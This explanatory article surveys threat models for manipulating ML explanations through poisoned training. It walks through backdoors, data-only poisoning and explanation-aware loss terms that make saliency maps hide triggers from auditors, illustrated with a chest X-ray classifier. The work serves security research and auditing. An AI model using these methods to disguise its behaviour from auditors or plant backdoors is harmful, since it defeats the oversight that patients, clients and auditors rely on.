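# Threat models for manipulating model explanations through poisoned training

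## Explanations, poisoned training and what a threat model states

An explanation method is a procedure for finding which parts of an input led a trained machine-learning model to its prediction. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each feature of the input (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) a relevance score. For images, the scores are shown as a heatmap, or saliency map. Developers use these maps to debug models, and auditors use them to judge whether a model decides on acceptable grounds. Since at least 2019, researchers have shown that a person who influences a model's training can make its later explanations misleading while its predictions still look normal. Published attacks make very different assumptions about how much that person controls and knows. A threat model is a statement of these assumptions.

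Suppose a hospital, the client, buys a chest X-ray classifier from an outside company, the supplier, which collected the scans, trained a neural network on them and delivered the weights. The hospital runs the classifier on a thousand of its own labelled scans and counts the errors. A radiologist, acting as auditor, then examines the saliency maps for some of those scans to see whether a finding of pneumonia rests on the clouded part of the lung or on something irrelevant, such as the lettering in the corner of the film. The classifier may pass both checks even if somebody interfered with its training.

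### Where the scores come from

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that the hospital might use. Gradient saliency is the earliest gradient-based method among them. For each pixel i, it measures how much the pneumonia score f would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter, using the size of the derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. One backward pass through the network computes this value for every pixel. However, the derivative covers only tiny changes. A cloudy patch may have pushed the score so high that slightly more or less cloud makes no difference, and its pixels then get saliency values close to zero even though the prediction depends on them.

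Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, drops the negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the scan, so the radiologist sees a blurry highlight over a region.

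Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and moves backwards one layer at a time. At each step it splits a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, usually in proportion to what each contributed. A conservation rule keeps the total constant from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It hides parts of the scan in many random combinations, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's coefficients are the relevance scores.

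SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the ones before it, taken over every possible order of the features. Computing this exactly takes 2^d evaluations for d features, which is generally impractical beyond about twenty features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose variant, therefore samples combinations of features and solves a regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

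Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation are white-box methods, since they use the model's parameters or gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP are black-box methods: they submit inputs and read outputs. If the supplier kept the weights and sold the hospital access to a web service, the hospital could still run LIME but not Grad-CAM. (Some other members of the SHAP family do use the model's internals.)

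Explanation methods also give conflicting results without any tampering. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example, f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, credits each feature with one half if the reference is (0, 0) and gives all the credit to x₂ if the reference is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their reference. The disagreement can be large on real tasks. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two conflicting maps of one scan are therefore weak evidence of tampering.

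### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoned training means any malicious interference with training, whether through the data, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or the procedure. A data-only adversary adds or alters training samples but does not run the training. In the example, this could be a clinic that contributes scans to the supplier's collection. A training-process adversary runs the training, and so also chooses the loss function and the final weights. This could be the supplier or an employee with the right access.

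Poisoning can make a model worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. To plant one in the X-ray classifier, an adversary stamps a small black square onto some training scans and labels them "pneumonia" whatever they show. The network learns to predict pneumonia when the square is present and otherwise learns to classify scans as usual.

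Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, carried out nearly this attack. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. Their adversary is data-only and does not know the network's settings or how long training will last. The trigger was a black square of 3×3 pixels. At its best, the network reported the target disease, with a confidence of at least 0.6, on 99.9 per cent of the triggered scans that did not show that disease. On clean scans it reached an AUROC of 0.851, against 0.846 for a network without the backdoor. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks sick above healthy; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) The attack's weakness is that it required triggers on 40 per cent of the training images, probably far more than one contributing clinic could supply.

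### The parts of a threat model

Security research usually describes attackers along a few dimensions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the stage of the model's life cycle and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for attacks on explanations needs only four parts: the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and the constraints that keep the attack unnoticed.

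Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a systematisation of attacks on explanation methods, combine the four in one optimisation problem:

minimise obj over what A(K) can produce, subject to ω₁ ∧ … ∧ ω_N

The goal, obj, is a quantity that decreases as the attack improves. A is the adversary, and the capability is what A can produce. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish altered inputs, an altered model, and an altered system, in which the adversary also controls how the explanations are generated. K is the adversary's knowledge, which may include the original inputs, the network's architecture and weights, and the explanation method with its settings. The conditions ω are constraints, some of which limit the capability, for instance by forbidding changes to the architecture, while others describe what would expose the adversary.

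The most important condition on a manipulated model concerns its predictions and has two versions. F denotes an honestly trained reference model, and F′ denotes the manipulated one.

- F′ is ε-accurate if its test accuracy falls short of the clean model's by at most ε: acc(F) − acc(F′) ≤ ε.
- F and F′ are ε-agreeing if they give different answers on at most a share ε of inputs: 1 − Pr[F(x) = F′(x)] ≤ ε.

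Requiring the clean and manipulated models to agree on individual scans is much stricter than requiring them to have similar accuracy. Suppose the clean classifier gets 900 of the hospital's 1,000 scans right, the manipulated one gets 895 right, and the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "healthy". Their accuracies differ by 0.005, but if the clean model's 100 errors and the manipulated model's 105 errors are on different patients, the models disagree about 205 scans. Requiring them to disagree on no more than 0.005 of the scans would allow only five disagreements. A paper that reports only unchanged accuracy therefore provides weaker evidence than a reader may suppose that the model still behaves as it did.

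The hospital cannot compute either quantity, because both refer to a clean model that it does not have and that may never have existed. It can instead set a minimum. In the threat model of Nwadike and colleagues, the user accepts the classifier if its performance on an independent test set reaches a fixed level. A backdoor barely lowers performance on such a test, because no scan in it carries the trigger. The adversary risks discovery again when they start using the trigger. In the same experiments, the best AUROC over all scans was still about 0.85 when one test scan in a thousand carried the square, and 0.76 when one in ten did.

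### Types of attack, on the X-ray classifier

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by the adversary's goals for the prediction and the explanation. The adversary may want each to change, want it to stay the same, or have no preference. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the adversary wants to change the prediction and has no goal for the explanation. Attacks that have a goal for the explanation fall into three types.

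A prediction-preserving attack changes only the explanation. Suppose an honestly trained classifier leans on the lettering in the corner of the film, because a ward with many pneumonia patients marks its scans in its own way. The supplier knows this and, instead of curing the fault, trains a version that gives the same diagnoses while its saliency maps no longer show the corner. (Where the hidden ground is a person's sex or race, the name for this is fairwashing.)

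An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but not the explanation. The poisoned classifier labels a healthy scan with the black square "pneumonia", but produces the map that the clean classifier would have produced for the same scan without the square, so nothing on the map points to the trigger.

A dual attack changes both the prediction and the explanation. The model labels the healthy scan "pneumonia", and the map highlights a patch of the lower lung that does not contain the square.

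Which type serves an adversary best depends on who or what checks the map. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) point out in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* that an attacker gains nothing by getting malware classified as harmless if the explanation still lists its malicious features. Similarly, a radiologist who sees "pneumonia" beside the map of a healthy lung has a reason to look again, whereas a dual attack that highlights a believable patch appears to confirm the diagnosis. An automatic filter that searches maps for small bright squares would miss both attacks.

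Attacks that change the explanation also differ in how precisely they determine the new explanation. Let h(x) be the clean explanation of scan x, h′(x) the manipulated one and d a distance between explanation maps. Noppel and Wressnegger write the objectives roughly as follows.

| Scope | Quantity to minimise | On the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | d(h′(x), r), with r a fixed map | Every scan yields the same bright oval over the lungs |
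| Untargeted | 1 / d(h′(x), h(x)) | The map may show anything, as long as it is far from the clean one |
| Semi-targeted | d(h′(x), μ(h(x), x)), with μ a rule for altering the clean map | The clean map with the corner lettering blanked out |

These formulas require the adversary to know different things. A targeted attack requires only the picture r that the adversary wants to show. The untargeted and semi-targeted objectives contain h(x), so the adversary needs a clean model, or a stand-in for one, to know what to move away from or what to edit. A supplier can train a clean model, but a clinic that contributes scans would have to guess at the supplier's network. All three objectives also contain h′, so an adversary who optimises them directly has to choose an explanation method beforehand.

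### Manipulated compared with what?

So far, "manipulated" has meant "different from the clean model's explanation", which is the usual convention. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write the common attacks in a single notation. When an attack changes the model, the formula compares the altered model's explanation with the original model's. For poisoned training data, the formula requires only that the two explanations differ.

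A radiologist instead wants the map to show why the classifier in front of her made its prediction, however it was trained. For a scan with a trigger, the reason is fairly clear, because if painting over the trigger square makes the finding of pneumonia disappear, the square caused that finding. An explanation is faithful if it shows the features on which the model's output depends.

The two standards give different results for an ordinary backdoor. Nwadike and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their poisoned classifier and published the maps for one example scan. Without the trigger, the map highlighted the middle of the lungs. With the trigger, it highlighted the sternum, where the square was, and maps from a middle layer of the network located the square more precisely. The explanation plainly differs from the clean scan's map, so the poisoning has altered it by Baniecki and Biecek's convention.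 Yet it is faithful, and is the one piece of evidence that could expose the attack. An explanation-preserving attack gives the opposite results, since its map matches the clean one perfectly but is unfaithful.

| Case | Against the clean model's map | Against the poisoned model's real reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, map highlights the trigger | Differs | Matches |
| Explanation-preserving attack | Matches | Does not match |
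| Dual attack | Differs | Does not match |
| Prediction-preserving attack that hides the lettering | Differs | Does not match |

A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still mislead its reader, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not what that evidence was. The square in the experiment sat in the centre of the image, over the breastbone, which is an odd basis for diagnosing most lung diseases. If the same nine pixels were in the lower lung, Grad-CAM, working correctly, would highlight a place where pneumonia often appears, and the radiologist would draw the wrong conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test triggers in clinically plausible positions.

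Maps also miss triggers when nobody has attacked the explanations. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted ordinary backdoors in 36 image classifiers and used the known trigger locations to test seven explanation methods. Only one, a black-box method, could uncover the whole trigger region. One of their tests replaces the pixels that a method highlights with those of the original image and counts how often the correct prediction returns. For a 40×40 trigger in the corner of the image, replacing Grad-CAM's region restored the prediction in 13 per cent of cases on the VGG-16 network and in every case on ResNet-50. So if the hospital learned that its classifier had a backdoor which the maps had never shown, it could not infer that the adversary had designed it to evade saliency maps. Any experiment on hiding triggers from explanations therefore has to compare its maps with those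 from an ordinary backdoor in the same network.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues do not guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Covering part of a scan with a square also hides what was underneath, which could itself affect the prediction. Their benchmark instead uses a semi-transparent watermark that overlaps with varying image content. It checks that when the trigger pixels are removed, the false class loses support and the true class regains it. This makes the real reasons for a prediction more certain, but only in experiments where the researchers planted the trigger themselves.

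The two standards also lead to different judgements of models built by well-meaning developers. To stop a model from using the background, some developers add a term to the loss function that rewards it when its explanation falls on the right part of the image. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this closely resembles an adversary's manipulation, and they ask whether such a model drops the spurious feature or whether its developers have accidentally forged its explanations. If a supplier trained the X-ray classifier this way, its maps would highlight the lungs and differ from an ordinary model's maps, whether or not the lettering still affected its predictions. The hospital could check this better by covering the lettering and running the scans again than by studying the maps.

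## An adversary who controls only the training data

A data-only adversary, such as the clinic that contributes chest X-rays, can tamper with samples, but the supplier trains the classifier on them with a standard loss function. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides the possible changes into altering labels, altering inputs while keeping their labels, and altering both, which includes inventing whole samples. The clinic can enter a false diagnosis as a label, but it can't enter a false saliency map, because an ordinary training set contains no saliency maps.

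### Why the influence has to be indirect

A classifier f with weights θ learns by minimising a sum over its training samples, Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ). The loss ℓ, usually cross-entropy, is high when the model gives a sample's label a low probability. The sum includes no explanations, so training does not directly constrain the explanation map later computed for a scan. Two sets of weights that give the same predictions have the same loss, even if their maps differ.

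An adversary who runs the training can get around this by changing the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020), Fang and Choromanska attach false saliency maps to poisoned images and train with a loss that compares the model's maps with the false ones. If a supplier trained on the same images and maps with only cross-entropy, the maps would have no effect.

Altered data can still change the explanations by changing what the model relies on, as an ordinary backdoor does when its trigger shows up on the saliency map. Producing a map chosen in advance without changing the diagnosis is much harder, because the adversary must find samples whose effect on the weights under ordinary training also produces that map.

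### Surrounding one image with poison

Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, made what they describe as the first attempt to manipulate explanations by poisoning training data. They choose one test image as the target and draw the explanation map they want for it. They then construct training images so that a model trained on them gives the target a map closer to the drawn one. They aim to keep the target's predicted class unchanged.

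Zhang and colleagues surround the target with poisoned images in feature space, the space of values that the network's later layers compute from an image. The final layer receives similar values for images that are close together in this space, so training on the target's neighbours also affects the target. They make the poisons by slightly altering the target itself and training images from its class. A labeller who checked these images would probably find no wrong labels.

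Let T be the target, c its class, r the desired map, h(T; θ) the map that the explanation method produces for T, and P a poison image. In slightly simplified notation, the adversary solves

minimise over P: ‖h(T; θ̂) − r‖ + λ₁‖P − T‖ + λ₂ ℓ(T, c; θ̂)

where θ̂ are the weights that minimise the ordinary training loss on the clean samples and the poisons together.

The first term is the distance between the target's map and the desired one. The second keeps the poison close to the target, which increases its influence there. The third is the classifier's loss on the target, and keeping it low preserves the target's class. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

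P appears only in the second term. It affects the map and the class only through θ̂, the result of the supplier's training. The problem therefore has two levels, an outer one in which the adversary chooses P and an inner one in which training produces θ̂. Solving it exactly would require training a network to completion after every small change to a poison. Zhang and colleagues approximate the solution by repeating three steps.

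1. From the current weights θ, they compute a small update that lowers the adversary's objective. Call the result θ*. An adversary who ran the training could simply keep these weights.
2. They change the poison's pixels so that the ordinary training loss becomes lower at θ* than at θ. For each pixel they compare the slope of the loss at the two sets of weights, and move the pixel by an amount proportional to ∂L(θ)/∂P − ∂L(θ*)/∂P, where L is the training loss.
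3. They discard θ*, return to θ and take one ordinary training step on a batch that includes the poisons.

In the second step, the clinic contributes images that a network with weights θ* would classify better than the present network does. The clinic cannot make the supplier adopt θ*, but ordinary training on these images moves the weights toward it. A limit on the size of the changes keeps each poisoned image similar to its original.

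The supplier's training run will differ from the adversary's, because networks start from random weights and train on batches in random order. Poisons tuned to one run may fail in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore train several networks with different starting weights and average the pixel changes that the second step computes for each. They write that this helps significantly, but report no results without the averaging.

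### What the adversary has to know

Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box adversary, who knows the architecture and parameters of both the classifier and the explanation method. A clinic could not know the classifier's final parameters, because they do not exist when the poisons go into the collection. The algorithm can run without them, but it needs the architecture, the clean training set and enough computing power to train copies. In the image experiment, the classifier started from weights that others had trained on ImageNet, a public image collection, so an adversary could download nearly the same starting weights.

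The adversary also has to know the explanation method, because the first term contains h, and has to know the target image. In the X-ray example, the clinic would need the scan of the patient whose map it wants to change, and would need it before the supplier trains the classifier. This could happen if the clinic knew which scans an auditor would examine, but hardly with a patient who first comes to the hospital a year later.

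### How far the maps moved

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets. For Stanford Dogs, which has 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds, they used a ResNet, a standard image network. For the medical records of 9,703 women aged 65 and over, collected for research on osteoporotic fractures, they used a small two-layer network. They drew ten targets from each dataset and attacked gradient saliency and class activation mapping (CAM). CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps by the final layer's parameters instead of by gradients.

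The number of poisons varied by target but was typically below 10 per cent of the training set. Nine tenths of each dataset was used for training, so 10 per cent is about 1,850 dog photographs or 870 patient records. The average breed has about 154 training photographs. If all the poisons belonged to the target's breed, as the choice of starting images suggests, even a 1 per cent share would more than double the number of photographs of that breed, and 10 per cent would multiply it by about thirteen. Anyone who counted photographs per breed would notice. Altering existing photographs would avoid the surplus, but the whole breed makes up less than 1 per cent of the training set, which limits the number of poisons to below that share.

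Zhang and colleagues measured success by comparing the features highlighted in the manipulated map with those highlighted in the desired one. The Jaccard score is the number of features highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one, so 1 means identical regions and 0 means no overlap. They also measured the average difference between the two maps' scores, where lower is better. The baseline blends the target with ten training samples whose maps already resemble the desired one.

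| Dataset and method | Jaccard, baseline | Jaccard, attack | Difference, baseline | Difference, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, gradient | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Dogs, CAM | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Fracture, gradient | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Fracture, CAM | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The attack beat the baseline every time, but the maps stayed far from what the adversary wanted. For two highlighted regions of equal size, a Jaccard score of 0.31 means they share just under half their area, and 0.22 means a little over a third. On the fracture data, the gradient attack reached about 15 per cent.

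Some of the overlap may also come from maps that grew instead of moving. In the one example that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, they wanted the map to highlight the middle left of a dog photograph, and they note that the highlighted region expanded. A map that highlights more of the image overlaps more with any desired region. They don't report how much the target's untouched map overlapped with the desired one. That overlap was probably small, given how badly the baseline did, but without the figure we can't tell how much of the 0.31 the poison produced.

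Zhang and colleagues worry that a shifted explanation map could mislead a doctor about where a lesion is. A map that spreads over both the lesion and healthy tissue is poorly suited to this, because it looks imprecise and still highlights the lesion.

They also did not report the classifiers' accuracy after poisoning, although preserving it is part of the stated goal and the third term of the objective protects only the target's own label. They did not test the poisons on an architecture other than the assumed one, on a second explanation method or against any defence. They also did not check whether the poisoned classifier had begun to use the middle left of the photograph, in which case the new map was correct. The experiment therefore shows that training data can shift a chosen map some way from the clean one, but not that they can make it false.

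### A hidden trigger through data alone

In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger still considered it an open question whether data poisoning was relevant to attacks on explanations. They did not see how an adversary could carry out such an attack by altering only inputs or labels, and they thought the encirclement method of Zhang and colleagues took a lot of effort for the few samples it affects. In his doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) keeps this assessment and calls the subject largely unexplored. He also reports on a 2024 master's thesis that tried to use data alone to plant a backdoor that controls the explanation whenever an input carries the trigger, a more ambitious goal than changing one explanation map.

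The thesis used gradient alignment. In each training step, the gradient of the loss on the current batch determines how the weights change. An adversary who ran the training would follow the gradient of a loss that includes explanations. Gradient alignment instead alters the images in each batch, within a fixed limit, until the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss points in nearly the same direction. In the thesis, this took around 100 optimisation steps per batch, each involving both losses. The victim then trained a model from scratch on the altered batches, so every image in the training set was poisoned, but the labels were unchanged.

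The attack worked in some settings but failed when the victim used a different model of graphics card or a different batch order. Random data augmentation, such as flipping or cropping images during training, also hindered it substantially.

The attack is probably fragile because each batch steers the model correctly only from the weights that the adversary expects it to have at that moment. A different batch order, or even different rounding on other hardware, slightly changes the weights, so the next batch steers the model slightly wrong and the errors add up. The adversary must supply every image and know the batch order and the hardware, so they need much of the power of someone who runs the training, but their attack is far less reliable.

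One method was unstable, but others might not be. Noppel gives only a summary, without success rates, and does not mention trying Zhang and colleagues' approach of averaging over several training runs. Averaging might not be enough here, because a backdoor has to work on images the adversary has never seen, while Zhang and colleagues needed to influence only one known image. Noppel's later attack avoids this difficulty by poisoning the data only to change the prediction and altering the input at inference time to disguise the explanation.

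A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no further data-only attack on feature attributions.

### Training data that contain explanations

Developers who reward a model when its explanation falls on the right part of the image need training data with those regions marked. Noppel points out that these annotations give attackers a new way to poison the data. If the supplier's collection includes radiologists' outlines of the cloudy region, the clinic can submit false outlines with its scans. The supplier's own loss function then rewards the classifier for explanations that match the false outlines, so the clinic doesn't need to know the architecture or solve a two-level optimisation. Noppel raises this as a possibility and reports no experiment on it.

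Something similar can happen in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by training on their own records and sending the results to a server, without pooling their data. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which participants also send summaries of their explanations, which the server combines into a common estimate of the features that matter for each class. A malicious participant submits a summary that overweights a chosen group of features, regardless of its data, while keeping its own prediction loss within a tolerance. This participant runs part of the training, so it is not a data-only adversary. It has full access to its own model but needs only black-box access to the shared one, because the system accepts explanations directly.

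*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) concerns the credit each participant receives for its contribution to the shared model, a different kind of attribution from a saliency map. Its adversaries raise or lower that credit without harming accuracy.

### Counterfactual explanations, which labels can reach

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed the decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been €2,000 higher. Formally, the method looks for the change δ that minimises

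ℓ(F(x + δ), y′) + C · cost(δ)

where F is the model, x the applicant's record and y′ the outcome she wants. The first part penalises changes that fail to produce that outcome, and the second penalises expensive ones. The constant C balances the two. The price of the recommended change is the cost of recourse.

A counterfactual explanation depends on the distance between the applicant and the model's decision boundary. Labels move the boundary directly, so the obstacle that protects saliency maps is absent. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, use this to make recourse harder. They take rejected cases close to the boundary, compute the nearest change that would get each one approved, and add a training record labelled "rejected" at that point or somewhat beyond it. If the model originally approved incomes above €40,000, adding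 records of rejected applicants who earn €41,000 or €42,000 pushes the threshold up, so someone who earns €38,000 needs a larger increase in income to be approved.

The adversary must be able to add training records, query a model for predictions and run a method that generates counterfactuals, but doesn't need to know the model's internals. Artelt and colleagues also prove that the attack works on a simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest training record. Adding one record at the point on the decision boundary closest to a rejected applicant, with that applicant's label, always increases how much the applicant must change to be accepted.

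Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on data about loans, diabetes and crime rates, with three kinds of classifier. With 10 per cent poison, which for the loan data means about 80 invented records beside some 800 real ones, the median cost rose in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier for two of the four explanation methods. A third method, which favours plausible changes, needed 20 per cent poison for the same result. For the fourth, FACE, which looks for a path of feasible intermediate steps, costs still fell slightly in three of the nine combinations at 40 per cent poison. All the poisons were generated with one method, DiCE, so an adversary does not have to use the same method as the bank.

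In a second experiment, they poisoned only the records of one sex or race to widen the gap in cost between groups. The gap usually widened, but by less, and often only with 40 or 50 per cent poison. Two standard outlier detectors found a smaller share of the invented records than random guessing did.

This is the clearest success for a data-only adversary in the literature on explanations, but unlike a forged saliency map, the explanation accurately describes a harmful change in the model. The poisoned model rejects people whom it would have approved before, so the applicant does need the higher income. The attack therefore changes predictions too. Artelt and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added poison, most of all when they targeted everyone instead of a subgroup or an individual. A bank that compared the model with a clean one would see different decisions for applicants between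 the old and new boundaries.

### Two other attacks called poisoning

The literature also uses "data poisoning" for attacks that leave the model alone. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, attack partial dependence, a method that shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To plot the effect of age on predicted heart disease, an analyst sets every patient's age to 40, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages:

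PD(z) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with the feature set to z)

The curve depends on both the model f and the N patients over whom the analyst averages. Baniecki and colleagues change the patients and leave the model unchanged. In their scenario, a developer wants to hide from an auditor that a heart-attack model depends on a patient's sex, and gives the auditor a doctored dataset for the analysis. They could make the dependence on sex seem to vanish or seem strong by altering three other variables and leaving the sex column untouched. The average shift in the variables' distributions was only 0.026 in the first case and 0.023 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no change. One of their two algorithms requires only the model's predictions.

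Such an adversary does not need to influence training, but does need an auditor who accepts the dataset they supply. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor cannot see the original data, and they list this assumption as a limitation. An auditor can prevent the attack by computing the curve on independently collected records. This precaution does not work against poisoned training, because the manipulation is in the model's weights.

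The shared name causes confusion. Artelt and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as changes to the training data and object that nobody measured the damage to the model's predictive performance. The attack on partial dependence does no such damage, because it leaves the model fixed. Baniecki and Biecek give the two cases separate formulas in their survey, one with the model fixed and one in which it changes. For the second case they cite three works but not the one by Zhang and colleagues, which they group with backdoors although it uses no trigger. Their table of individual attacks, however, lists that work under data poisoning, where it is the only entry that changes the model.

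Attacks that use explanations as a tool can also be confused with attacks that manipulate them. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) use SHAP values to find the features that most influence a malware detector. They build a trigger from those features and plant it in harmless programs, which enter the training set through public collections with correct labels. The detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. They aim to change the detector's predictions and do not try to control any explanation computed afterwards.

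Their results show that poisoning can change a model's predictions much more easily than its explanations. With 6,000 poisoned programs, 1 per cent of the training set, and a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351, the detector recognised less than 3 per cent of the marked malware that a clean detector had caught. Its accuracy on ordinary programs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. An adversary without access to the detector, who computed the SHAP values on a substitute model, still cut its accuracy on marked malware by about 82 per cent with a 16-feature trigger. When the adversary also had to restrict the trigger to 17 features that can be changed without breaking a Windows program, the detector missed a little under half of the marked malware. The adversary can use that trigger on any malware later. Zhang and colleagues poisoned up to ten times as large a share of the training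 data and used knowledge of the architecture, but only partly shifted the explanation map of one image.

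## An adversary who controls the training procedure

The supplier of the X-ray classifier chooses the loss function, unlike a clinic that only contributes scans. The supplier can add a term that grows whenever the model's saliency map differs from the one the supplier wants.

### The explanation term in the loss

In 2023, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, described one loss that covers all three types of attack on explanations. They start from an honestly trained model with weights θ₀ and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training, on a mixture of clean images and images with a trigger. For an image x with label y, they minimise

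L(x, y; θ) = (1 − λ) · CE(x, y; θ) + λ · d(h(x; θ), rₓ)

CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction. The second part penalizes a wrong explanation, using the distance d between the map that the explanation method currently produces, h(x; θ), and the target map for this image, rₓ. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation counts relative to the prediction.

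Suppose two candidate models both classify a healthy scan containing the black square as "pneumonia", each with a cross-entropy of 0.05. The first model's map highlights the square and has a distance of 1.5 from the target. The second model's map leaves the square out and has a distance of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the losses are 0.775 and 0.075, so training strongly favours the second model. With λ = 0, which is ordinary training, both losses are 0.05, so training favours neither model.

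The adversary trains the model to give clean images their true labels and the same explanation maps as the original model. An auditor who examines ordinary scans should therefore see familiar maps. For triggered images, the adversary chooses a label and a target map, and this choice determines the type of attack.

| Type of attack | Label of a triggered image | Target map of a triggered image |
|---|---|---|
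| Prediction-preserving | The true label | A map the adversary has drawn |
| Dual | The adversary's class | A map the adversary has drawn, or the clean map inverted |
| Explanation-preserving | The adversary's class | The original model's map of the same image without the trigger |

The last row requires the clean map of every training image. The supplier has these maps because it holds the original model and the images without triggers. It can also add triggers to as many samples as it likes. In the image experiments, half of the fine-tuning samples contained a trigger. A clinic could hardly supply that large a share of triggered samples, but a supplier can generate them on its own computers, where no client sees them.

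### Why the explanation method must be differentiable

Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Once the loss contains the explanation h, the adversary needs the slope of h as well, ∂h/∂θ. For gradient saliency, the map is already a derivative of the model's output f with respect to the pixels, so the adversary has to differentiate a second time, by the weights:

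∂h/∂θ = ∂²f / ∂x ∂θ

(This leaves out the absolute value in the saliency formula.)

Most image networks make this difficult because their neurons apply the function ReLU, max(0, z), which is two straight lines meeting at zero. The second derivative is zero on both lines, so the calculation loses all information about how changing the weights would switch neurons on or off. During fine-tuning, Noppel and colleagues replace ReLU with Softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)), a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, and set β to 8. They then restore ReLU, so that the client receives a network of the ordinary design, and measure the attack on that network.

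Grad-CAM and relevance propagation are built from sums, products and averages, which are easy to differentiate. A method that returned only a ranked list of features would be harder to attack directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the ranking unchanged. The adversary could still train on the scores behind the ranking.

The requirement does not by itself rule out attacks on black-box methods. If LIME's altered copies of an input are fixed and its linear fit is ordinary weighted least squares, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs on those copies, and those outputs are differentiable with respect to the classifier's weights. An adversary could therefore in principle include LIME in the loss, but would have to run the classifier on many copies of every training image. The 2023 paper attacks only white-box methods, which it describes as the harder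 case because they usually give more faithful results.

### Separate losses for clean and triggered images

*Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, whose conference version appeared in 2022, had already used an explanation term to train a backdoor that preserves predictions. Fang and Choromanska's adversary trains and publishes a network, which users download, test on their own data and find nothing wrong with. When an input carries the trigger, the network is meant to still predict correctly but produce a misleading explanation map.

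They write one loss for clean images and another for triggered ones. Apart from a scaling factor common to both, the losses are

clean image: β · CE + α · d(h(x; θ), h(x; θ₀))

triggered image: β · CE + P

where θ₀ again denotes the original model, d is the mean squared difference, and α and β are weights. P comes in two versions. In the targeted attack, it is the distance to a fixed map that highlights only the border of the image, where the object is unlikely to be. In the untargeted attack, the adversary looks up the few places that the original map scored highest and penalises the new model for scoring them highly. The original model fixes these places in advance, so the adversary never has to differentiate a ranking.

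Fang and Choromanska attacked Grad-CAM, SimpleGrad (a form of gradient saliency) and VisualBackProp. VisualBackProp averages the feature maps in each layer and multiplies the averages together from the last layer back to the first, without using gradients. Training on full-size maps was difficult for SimpleGrad and VisualBackProp, so the researchers averaged the maps over blocks of 16 or 32 pixels a side. With the larger blocks, a map of 224×224 pixels shrinks to 49 cells. The loss then controls roughly where the map is bright but not its fine detail.

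One set of experiments used photographs of 200 bird species and two networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, with a popular photo filter as the trigger. The other set used the public chest X-ray collection and DenseNet-121, the type of network Nwadike and colleagues used for their ordinary backdoor. Its trigger was a moiré pattern, the wavy stripes that appear when somebody photographs a screen, so a radiologist would probably attribute it to the camera.

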